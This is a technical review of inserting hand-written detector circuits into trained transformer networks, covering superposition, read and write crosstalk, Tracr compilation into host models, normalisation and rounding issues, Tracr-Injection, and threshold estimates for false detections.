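# Inserting hand-written detector circuits into trained networks: crosstalk, capacity and survival under fine-tuning

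## Background: hand-written circuits, features and superposition

A detector circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that recognises some condition in the input and, when the condition holds, writes a signal or changes the network's behaviour. Networks acquire such circuits in training, and an engineer can also write one in by setting some of the weights to chosen values. But the receiving network, or host, already uses its internal space for many things it has learned, and the new circuit has to share that space.

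Qwen2.5-0.5B is an open language model with 494 million parameters in 24 layers. Given the prompt "Input: hot Output:", it usually repeats the word. Someone who wants it to answer such prompts with the antonym, and otherwise behave as before, could overwrite the three lists of 896 numbers that belong to a single hidden unit. Two of the lists determine when the unit fires, and the third determines what it adds to the computation when it does.

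*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tried this with a script. The script set the first two lists to respond to the end of an Input/Output prompt, and the third to the shift that sixteen worked examples cause in the model's internal state. Changing 2,688 numbers this way raised accuracy on unseen words from 0% to about 84%, compared with 94% for the unedited model with the sixteen examples in its prompt. The same script got almost nothing right on two arithmetic tasks, so the recipe is not general, but a unit written by formula can evidently perform a useful function inside a trained model.

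### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

A transformer, the architecture of Qwen and most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

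Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers). Attention layers move information from one token position to another, so a detector whose condition spans several tokens needs them to combine the evidence. MLP layers process each position separately, and the unit in the antonym example is in an MLP layer.

This additive design makes insertion easy, because a new unit only has to add one more term to a sum. But every later layer can read that term, whether or not the engineer intended it to. Room in the stream is also scarce. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many units as dimensions can already have written to the stream. The engineer cannot look for free space by checking which coordinates stay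 near zero. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason for the free directions to line up with the coordinates.

### An MLP unit as a key and a value

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of MLP layers on which most hand-written detectors rest. Leaving out bias terms, the output of the layer for a stream vector $x$ is

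$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,$$

where $f$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The vector $k_i$ holds the input weights of unit $i$. It is the unit's key: the unit fires to the extent that $x$ points along it. The vector $v_i$ holds the output weights and is the unit's value, the thing that the unit adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fired. (Attention layers have vectors of the same names, which do a different job.) Later interpretability work, such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still writes the layer in this form.

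Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys of a trained model act as detectors. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text prefixes that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 13 to text ending in a range of times. But the keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. When a hand-written unit is active, hundreds of others are therefore adding their values too.

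Qwen's MLP units differ slightly from the formula. Each has two input vectors, one in a matrix called $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one in $W_{\text{up}}$, and multiplies the two responses together after passing the first through a smooth relative of the ReLU, $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. Skianis and Likas describe a construction that sets both input vectors to $\alpha k$, for a key $k$ and a positive scale $\alpha$, and the output vector to $v/(\alpha\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha))$. Writing $s = k \cdot x$ for the match between key and stream, the unit then adds

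$$\frac{s\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha s)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\; v .$$

At $s = 1$ this is exactly $v$. For a match $s$ between 0 and 1 it is at most $s^2 v$, so a stray match of 0.1 lets through at most a hundredth of the value. The multiplication therefore acts as a gate, a mechanism that keeps a circuit's output near zero unless its detector responds, so no separate gate is needed.

### Features that share dimensions

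All of this would be harmless if the host kept its own information well away from $k$ and $v$, but it usually cannot because of how networks represent things. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or the last word being a verb, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. This is a hypothesis, though a good deal of evidence supports it, and the word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

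A space of 896 dimensions can hold at most 896 mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition means storing more features than that, along directions that are not all orthogonal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. They warn against inferring superposition from a unit that responds to several things. If two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, but the features do not interfere. The 3.6 patterns per key in Geva and colleagues' experiment are therefore compatible with superposition but do not establish it.

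The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature.

| Features present (strength 1) | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
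| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings for the two absent features are −½, and the ReLU sets both to the correct value of zero. When two are present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and, as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is independently present on 1% of inputs, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the proportion is 57%. Sparse features can share space with little interference because the bad rows of the table rarely occur.

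The example is easy in one respect because all its overlaps are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. If five arrows are spaced evenly round a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about +0.31, which a ReLU does not remove. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU (a negative bias) removes small positive errors too, but it also shrinks the true signal.

### The toy models

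The current account of superposition comes from 2022 experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, but the idea is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to earlier studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, and relates it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

The model's input $x$ lists the values of $n$ synthetic features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The model compresses $x$ into $m < n$ dimensions as $h = Wx$ and is trained to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance assigned to each feature. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on the sparsity $S$. When all features were always present, the model used its two dimensions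 for the two most important features and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

A trade-off between two terms in the loss explains superposition. Representing one more feature lowers the error on that feature, but its overlap with other features raises the error on them. In a purely linear model, overlap always raises the loss by at least as much as representing the extra feature lowers it. With a ReLU, negative overlap adds no error on inputs that contain a single feature, and such inputs come to dominate as sparsity grows.

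Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. For someone inserting a circuit, the safest thing to take from them is the mechanism. Training a network to represent many sparse features favors overlapping directions, and it tunes the network's biases and thresholds to those overlaps. Adding another direction afterward creates overlaps that the biases and thresholds were not tuned for.

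### Read crosstalk and write crosstalk

A hand-written unit touches the stream twice, through its key and through its value, and each contact can go wrong.

Read crosstalk is an unwanted response of the detector caused by existing features that overlap with its key. Suppose that a feature of the host has an overlap of 0.3 with the key $k$ of the antonym unit, and appears with strength 2 in a passage of ordinary prose that has nothing to do with antonyms. Then $s = 0.6$, and the unit adds as much as 36% of its value to that passage. Several weaker features can together produce the same match.

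Write crosstalk is an unwanted change in later computations, caused by overlap between the circuit's output and the directions those computations read. Even when the unit fires correctly, it adds $v$ to the stream, and any later unit whose key overlaps with $v$ responds slightly more or less than before. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage et al. (2021) call virtual weights, which directly measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. A gate limits write crosstalk on ordinary text by keeping the unit inactive there, but it gives no protection on the inputs the circuit is meant to detect, because the gate is open on those inputs.

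### Three ways of setting weights by hand

"By hand" covers three procedures, which make different assumptions about the host.

A compiler translates each step of a program into attention or MLP weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace, which is only possible if nothing else is using the space.

A closed-form edit starts from a trained weight matrix $W$ and a demand, that a chosen input $a$ should now produce a chosen output $b$. The smallest change that meets the demand is

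$$W' = W + \frac{(b - Wa)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2} .$$

For any other input $x$ the output moves by $(b - Wa)(a \cdot x)/\lVert a \rVert^2$, so the edit also changes the output for every input that overlaps with $a$. Meng and colleagues developed more refined edits of this kind in 2022 and 2023 to insert facts into GPT models. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that those methods compute the weight update from statistics of the model's forward passes but find the target output by gradient optimisation, so one step still requires training.

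Direct editing is the least constrained approach. A person, or an AI agent doing what Takehi and colleagues named weight-space programming, inspects the network and decides which numbers to change. This can closely resemble compiling. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) took a game-playing network written by GPT-6 Astra and had two language models translate it back into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it, averaged only 50%, against 82% for a simple comparison with the average image of each digit. That suggests hand-writing suits conditions that someone can spell out as rules. However, none of these networks was inserted into a host network, so the results don't measure crosstalk. *Can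 an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an agent may find an edit that improves a benchmark by searching, without understanding the network.

### What an inserted circuit puts at risk

Anyone who inserts a detector needs to know whether the circuit or the host network disturbs the other, how much of the network's capacity the circuit uses, and whether the circuit still works after further training. The capacity used can be fractional, because a direction that overlaps with others takes up only part of a dimension.

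Survival under fine-tuning is a concern because a key fits one particular arrangement of features. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *WeightCode* that copying a weight edit from one network to another that was trained independently did not reproduce the edit's benefit, but recomputing the edit for the new network did. A fine-tuned model stays much closer to its original than two independently trained networks are to each other, so this finding is only a reason to test whether inserted circuits survive fine-tuning.

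Inserting a circuit can disturb the host network in two ways, which call for different remedies. Overwriting a unit damages stored weights, destroying whatever the unit's old key and value did. An engineer can keep this damage small by choosing a near-silent unit, one that contributes almost nothing on ordinary inputs. Interference occurs when the circuit and the host use overlapping directions, even though every weight outside the circuit keeps its value. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a related effect within ordinary networks, where superposition produces useless connections between features. For a single unit, an engineer can measure damage and interference separately. Setting the old unit's output to zero and testing the host gives the damage. Writing the new unit and testing again gives a further change, which is the interference plus whatever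 the circuit was meant to do. The two effects are harder to separate when an edit is spread across a whole matrix.

Keeping an edit small protects well against damage but much less well against interference. In one group of 16 runs by Skianis and Likas, an AI agent edited the models, which then lost an average of 13 points on the other tasks when the prompt included worked examples. Two of those edits changed only 4,478 parameters, leaving more than 99.99% of the weights unchanged. The other tasks use the same Input/Output format, and the hand-written keys that Skianis and Likas examined responded to them about two-thirds as strongly as to their own task. Much of the loss therefore probably came from detectors that fired on the wrong task and added the wrong value.

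## What a compiled circuit assumes about the network around it

Compiling is the most predictable way to write weights by hand, because every weight follows from a line of a program. But a compiler such as Tracr also builds the rest of the network and lays everything out to suit that program, whereas a trained host already has its own layout. Moving a compiled circuit into a host mostly means translating between the two layouts, and a detector written by formula needs many of the same translations.

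### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable has one value at each token position. Elementwise operations compute a new variable from the values at the same position, roughly as an MLP layer does. To move information between positions, a program first uses `select` to mark which positions each token should look at, then uses `aggregate` to average a variable over the marked positions. Together these correspond to an attention head. Three lines are enough to compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

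```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr, the compiler from Lindner and colleagues, compiles such a program in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph that runs from the inputs (`tokens` and `indices`) to the output. Second, it lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. Third, it translates each node of the graph separately, turning `is_x` into a small MLP and the select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Fourth, it assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Fifth, it joins them through a shared residual stream, and sixth, it writes out the weight matrices.

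The fifth step matters most for insertion, because it sets up the orthogonal subspaces. Tracr reserves each variable's subspace through all the layers, even if the program needs the variable only briefly. A categorical variable, such as the token, takes one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot code). A numerical variable takes a single dimension. The example needs 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, including a constant 1 that MLP layers use as a bias, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x" they fill up like this:

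| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The attention head gives selected positions a raw score of 1 and all others 0. A special token at the start of the sequence gets ½, so it receives the attention when the selector marks nothing. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to 1. At the last "x", each of the four selected tokens gets almost exactly a quarter of the attention, so the head averages their values of 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get ½.

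### Private dimensions

Suppose an engineer pads these matrices with zeros to match a host network's width and pastes them in. The weights that read `is_x` now read some coordinate of the host's stream, which carries a mixture of the host's features. The circuit uses that mixture as if it were `is_x` and adds its results to the stream.

One way to make room for a circuit is to clear some directions in the host's residual stream. Sah (2026), in the single-author preprint *A CPU Inside an LLM*, tried this when inserting an arithmetic circuit into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, whose stream has 2,560 dimensions. With directions cleared by a singular value decomposition, the circuit produced the right number on 97.5% of problems, but the host's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Sah also shows that clearing $K$ directions removes at least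 the sum of the $K$ smallest variances of the activations, so a host with some variance in every direction always loses some variance.

The bound is less discouraging for a small detector. Sah's circuit in its final form uses 1,140 dimensions, whereas a detector may need only one or two, and the smallest variances can be tiny. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by deleting low-variance directions, and kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. The method chooses a separate set of directions for each block of the network, which a circuit spanning several layers can't easily do. Sah avoids clearing any directions by widening the stream, which takes more memory and computation.

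Without private dimensions, the circuit needs a change of basis. Let $c$ list the $D$ compiled variables, and let $h$ be the host's stream vector, with $d$ dimensions. The engineer chooses a $d \times D$ matrix $B$ whose columns are the host directions that will carry the variables. Wherever a compiled layer wrote $u$, it now writes $Bu$. To read the variables back, it uses

$$R = (B^\top B)^{-1} B^\top .$$

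If the stream is $h = Bc + r$, where $r$ is everything else that the host keeps there, then the circuit reads

$$Rh = c + Rr .$$

The compiled input matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ become $W_{\text{in}}R$ and the output matrices $W_{\text{out}}$ become $BW_{\text{out}}$. This stops the circuit's own variables from mixing but leaves the read crosstalk $Rr$. Nearly parallel columns in $B$ make the crosstalk worse because they lengthen the rows of $R$. If two columns of length 1 have a dot product of 0.9, the matching rows of $R$ are 2.3 times as long as they would be for perpendicular columns.

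Tracr's factor of 100 makes attention heads especially sensitive to $Rr$. If stray overlap raises the raw score of the token "a" from 1 to 1.01, the weight on "a" at the last "x" rises from 0.25 to 0.48, and `frac_prevs` falls from 0.50 to 0.35. A smaller factor would make the heads less sensitive to noise, but it would also separate selected from unselected tokens less sharply.

Rotating the whole stream, as described in the previous section, doesn't solve this problem, because the host and circuit rotate together and their overlaps stay the same. Rotation is mainly useful for choosing convenient coordinates, such as ones that put the low-variance directions last.

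### Inputs in the host's own code

The host network determines some columns of $B$. The compiled circuit needs a dimension that is 1 when the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, so the corresponding column has to be the direction along which the host represents that fact at the relevant layer. Tracr places its thresholds around the finite list of values from its second step, but the values in a host vary over a range, so the engineer has to measure where the threshold should go.

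The host may also split text into tokens differently from what the circuit expects. Granite packs one to three digits into a token, so numbers of up to six digits can have 51 different patterns of token lengths, and Sah's circuit has to handle all of them. The circuit's output also has to match the host's token format. An early version wrote answers one digit per token, and the number of school-maths problems Granite solved fell from 41 to 22 out of 60. The circuit had computed the right result in 18 of the 19 newly failed cases, but the host processed the unfamiliar tokens incorrectly, for instance as decimals.

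Positions also need translating. Tracr gives each position number its own dimension, but many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the attention vectors by an angle that depends on position. This matters little for the example program, because a causal host already restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens, which is all `prevs` requires. A detector that must look exactly two tokens back has to construct that distance from the host's rotation frequencies. Sah found that with only positive weights on those frequencies, other distances still received at least 61% of the intended distance's score. Allowing negative weights brought those scores below zero for distances up to 1,024 tokens. Granite's arithmetic accuracy was 96.7% with the negative weights and 15.0% without them.

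### Normalisation

Tracr's models have no normalisation layers, whereas most trained transformers normalise the stream before each attention and MLP layer. The common version, RMSNorm, turns coordinate $h_i$ into

$$\frac{\alpha_i\, h_i}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are learned scales and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The scales are fixed, so the engineer can divide them out by using $W_{\text{in}}R\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)^{-1}$ as the input matrix. The denominator is the harder part. It depends on everything in the stream, and Sah designed for a more than 250-fold range. An `is_x` of exactly 1 then arrives as a different number at each token.

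A weaker signal than expected reduces the output of a gated unit more than that of a plain one. If the signal arrives at half the expected size, the antonym unit in the previous section outputs at most a quarter of its intended value. Sah proves more generally that, without bias terms, the output of a single gated MLP layer shrinks at least as fast as the square of the scale, so no such layer can be an on/off switch at every scale.

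The simplest remedy is to measure the typical norm and scale the weights to suit it. That may be enough for one unit that works at one kind of position, such as the end of an Input/Output prompt, but it failed for Sah's long chain of operations (second row below). Sah tested the circuit in Granite and in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, leaving out one of the translations each time.

| Version of Sah's circuit | Granite: perplexity, arithmetic | Qwen: perplexity, arithmetic |
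|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.1, 96.7% | 29.8, 99.7% |
| Gates sized for one typical norm | 43.8, 8.3% | 1,400, 20.0% |
| Norm not corrected for the added dimensions | 82.3, 92.2% | 276, 50.0% |
| Circuit rotated 30 degrees off the coordinate axes | over 10⁸, 0% | over 10⁸, 0% |

The unmodified hosts have perplexities of 42.1 and 29.8 on the same text. In Qwen, the wrongly sized gates ruined ordinary text prediction as well as arithmetic, so a badly scaled circuit can also harm its host. The last row shows a second problem. RMSNorm scales each coordinate separately, so a rotation that mixes the coordinates changes what the network computes unless the scales are first absorbed into the neighbouring matrices.

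Sah's remedy for the varying norm is to keep a known constant $r_0$ in the stream next to each signal $v$, much like Tracr's constant 1, and to compute the ratio $v/r_0$. RMSNorm multiplies both by the same unknown factor, which cancels. An MLP layer cannot divide, but a sum over gated units at geometrically spaced scales comes very close:

$$\frac{v}{r_0} \approx \frac{12\,\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \frac{(e^{k\Delta} v)(e^{k\Delta} r_0)}{1 + \exp(e^{k\Delta} r_0)} .$$

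Here $\Delta$ is the spacing of the scales. If RMSNorm doubles both quantities, the sum only shifts along the series. At $\Delta = 0.55$, the error from using discrete scales is below 0.001% if the series is long enough to cover the range of norms. But the method uses dozens of units for a single division.

For a yes/no signal, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-written transformer constructions, recommends storing true as $(-1, +1)$ and false as $(+1, -1)$ in two dimensions. Both codes have the same mean and variance, so switching between them does not change the normalisation, and rescaling preserves the signs. In a host network, the signs would still carry the answer, but the size of the signal would vary with the rest of the residual stream.

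Older hosts such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. LayerNorm removes any part of the circuit's signal along that vector before the signal reaches the next layer, so each column of $B$ should sum to zero.

Normalisation also lets the circuit disturb the host even when their directions don't overlap, so an engineer who checks only dot products will miss this form of write crosstalk. If the circuit adds a vector at right angles to everything in the stream, the stream vector still gets longer, and the next RMSNorm shrinks all of the host's features. By Sah's formula, an added vector one tenth as long as the host's shrinks them by about 0.5%, and one of equal length shrinks them by 29%.

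### Rounding

Compiled circuits often rely on whole numbers staying whole. Many hosts compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every integer only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, who compiled a small story generator into layers added to a Qwen model, built their on/off decisions from two MLP units:

$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta) .$$

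For integers, this formula gives exactly 1 when $z$ reaches the threshold $\theta$ and 0 below it. But if $z$ exceeds $\theta$ by 256, the first term should be 257, which bfloat16 rounds to 256. The difference is then 0 even though $z$ is far above the threshold, so the detector misses strong evidence. Chawla and Dhiman avoid this by training the story generator so that the possible values of each sum span at most 511, which keeps either this formula or its mirror image exact.

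The alternative is to run the circuit at higher precision than the host. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent added gated heads and units to small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper computes the parts that need exact arithmetic in 64 bits and rounds once, when adding the result to the stream. Compressing the model later can undo this precision. When Sah reduced the circuit's weights to 8 and 4 bits, the errors reached 37 and 81, in calculations that tolerate less than 0.5. Compressing only the host and leaving the circuit in 32 bits caused no such failure. A detector with a single yes/no output and a wide margin should tolerate more rounding than multi-digit arithmetic does.

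### Other layers writing to the same stream

In the compiled model, only one MLP writes to `is_x`, so the value is still there when the attention head reads it. In a host network, every layer in between adds its own output, some of which lies along the direction that carries `is_x`. The term $Rr$ therefore changes from layer to layer, and measuring it where the circuit writes does not give its value where the circuit reads. Reading the value in the next layer limits this interference. Projecting the direction out of the intervening layers' output matrices would stop it, but would also remove whatever those layers were using the direction for.

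Tracr never erases a variable either. Leftover values are harmless in a network that contains only the compiled circuit, but in a host network they persist to the final layer and can shift the prediction. The risk is greater in models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, such as Qwen 3.5 4B. In these models, a direction that marks "the current token is 7" also raises the score of "7" as the next token. Sah cancels this effect by storing the mark in two dimensions that contribute equal and opposite amounts to the score. A circuit without such a pair can subtract the variable after its last use, which requires another unit.

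The host network's architecture can also affect whether a circuit works. The last 18 of the 42 layers in Google's Gemma 4 E4B reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers. Sah's circuit for evaluating logical expressions was right on all 64 test cases when placed in the first 19 layers, but on only 47.9% when placed in the last 18.

### Tracr's compression experiment

An engineer can also learn $B$ instead of choosing it. Lindner and colleagues did this for standalone Tracr models to study superposition in networks whose variables they knew. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix, shared by every layer, that maps the compiled variables into a smaller stream. Each layer writes through this matrix and reads through its transpose. The loss gave equal weight to the difference in the final output and the squared difference in each layer's output. Training took 300,000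 steps.

The example program could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but it deteriorated below 6. Because the variables are known, $B^\top B$ shows which ones share space. At 8 dimensions, the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves. The matrix had dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. The position codes, only one of which is active at a time, ended up in superposition. These results agree with the toy models described earlier. Unlike in those models, "x" and `is_x` also partly shared a direction, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis did not select the variables the program needs, because it keeps the directions of greatest variance whether or not the program uses them.

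The compressed models did not always remain faithful to the compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a sorting program, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and then moves the token to that position. Accuracy stayed almost perfect, but the individual layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The compiled model stored the target position as a one-hot code, while the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number. Training one matrix was enough to change how the circuit worked, even with every other weight frozen. Anyone who plans to monitor the intended variables therefore can't treat correct answers as evidence that those variables are still present.

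A later technique, strict interchange intervention training, is meant to address this weakness by training the compressed model so that intervening on an internal variable has the same effect as in the uncompressed one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 compiled programs that uses this technique instead of a linear projection.

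Lindner and colleagues also proposed, but did not build, a version of Tracr that would compile only part of a model, to replace part of a trained one. Researchers who think they know what a component does could then test this by swapping in a hand-coded version and checking whether the model still works. Nanda and colleagues had done this by hand in a small network that learned modular addition, where the idealised replacement could improve performance. Replacing a component is easier than adding a new one in one respect, because researchers can see from the old component which directions the rest of the network writes to and reads from.

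### Training the algorithm into a host

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, avoid the translations altogether. They compile a RASP program with Tracr, then fine-tune a pretrained model until its residual stream contains the compiled one. The loss is the sum of three terms with equal weight. The first is the ordinary prediction error on the task. The second aligns the two streams:

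$$L_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \bigl(1 - \cos(P h_i,\, c_i)\bigr),$$

where $h_i$ is the host's stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled model's stream, $k$ is the number of compiled layers, and $P$ is a linear map that training learns along with the host's weights. The third term penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

Vergara-Browne and Soto intervene after layer $k$ during training to make the host use the compiled variables and not merely carry them. They keep the part of the stream that $P$ reads and replace the rest with the corresponding part from another example in the batch, so only the part that $P$ reads carries reliable information about the current example. A later test on one task supports the idea, since adding noise to the answer's directions reduced accuracy more than adding the same amount to random directions.

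They tested three tasks on GPT-2-large, which scored essentially zero on all of them before injection. Afterward it scored 99.9% on checking whether several types of bracket balance, 99.2% on counting the letter "x", and 95.0% on adding two numbers. Fine-tuning without the alignment term and the replacement step gave scores between 99.7% and 100%. Injection seemed to do little harm to the host model's other abilities. Its perplexity on a Shakespeare text rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4, although such a high starting value makes the text poorly suited to detecting small losses. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed within 0.1 points of 58.8%. The sentiment classification score went from 67.4% to between 64.0% and 75.2%, but it also changed under ordinary fine-tuning, and with one random seed per experiment it is hard to tell an effect from noise.

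The more informative tests use inputs unlike the training data. The compiled programs would solve all four of the following perfectly:

| Test | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning without the compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets with the last one removed | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Sums that carry through every digit | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting in a text made only of "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting with every "y" changed to "z" | 4.6% | 3.0% |

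In the last and most damaging test, the injected version almost always gets the count wrong, even though the change cannot affect the compiled counting program, which ignores every letter except "x". The success with brackets is also ambiguous, because the injected model scored 99.1% with a type of bracket that the compiled program does not support, so whatever it learned there was not simply a copy of the program. Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.

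Distillation therefore loses the main advantage of compiling, which is knowing what the circuit does on untested inputs. Training also spreads the change over the host's weights, so the circuit has no clear boundary and cannot be switched off as a separate unit, and the earlier method of measuring damage and interference one after the other no longer applies. In return, gradient descent finds the host's directions, scales and tolerances automatically, and $P$ makes the variables readable on familiar inputs.

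Written circuits can fail too, but it is possible to work out where from their weights. All ten addition circuits that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote were exact on every test up to 30 digits. However, the agent reported that the carry can fail when the digits sum to 9 in each of five to eight consecutive columns.

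## Estimating crosstalk before changing any weights

An engineer who has chosen a detector's key and value can estimate much of its crosstalk with arithmetic before changing the host's weights. The simplest estimate treats the host's features as random directions. It predicts the detector's behavior on unrelated text fairly well but underestimates crosstalk on text about related subjects, for which the engineer needs activations measured in the host.

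### Read crosstalk from random directions

Suppose that $k$ features are active at a token, each with strength 1 and each along a random direction $a_j$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. The detector's key is a vector $w$ of length 1. (Earlier formulas used $k$ for the key, but here it counts features.) If the detector's own feature is absent, its reading consists entirely of crosstalk:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w \cdot a_j .$$

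Each overlap $w \cdot a_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is zero. The squared overlaps of $a_j$ with any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, which is 1, so the expected square of each is $1/d$. The variances of independent terms add, so $s$ has variance $k/d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, $d$ is 896. Nobody knows exactly how many features are active at a typical token, so this estimate assumes 50. A single overlap is typically about 0.033, but fifty of them add up to noise with a standard deviation of 0.236, nearly a quarter of the target signal. This noise is close to normally distributed, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will fire falsely on about 1.7% of tokens, and one with a threshold of 0.8 on about 0.035%.

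Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives the same variance and proves a bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For random directions, the chance of a reading above $t$ is at most $\exp(-dt^2/2k)$. This bound is 10.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.32% at 0.8, six to nine times the normal estimates. In Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting, a normal approximation was close to the true failure rate when failures were rare, which is the range that matters for a detector.

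### Choosing the threshold

When the feature is present, the reading is 1 plus the same noise. The detector misses the feature if the noise is below $t - 1$, so raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases missed ones. The last two columns assume that the feature is present at one token in a thousand.

| Threshold | False firing | Missed | False detections per million tokens | Missed, of 1,000 true cases |
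|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 17,100 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 0.55% | 4.5% | 5,500 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 0.15% | 10% | 1,500 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 0.035% | 20% | 350 | 199 |
| 0.9 | 0.007% | 34% | 70 | 336 |

The error rates are equal at 0.5, but with a condition this rare, about 95% of the firings would be false. If the condition holds at a fraction $p$ of tokens and a false detection costs $c$ times as much as a missed one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

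$$t^* = \frac12 + \frac{k}{d}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p} .$$

With $p = 0.001$, this is 0.89 if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed case is a hundred times as bad, it drops to 0.63.

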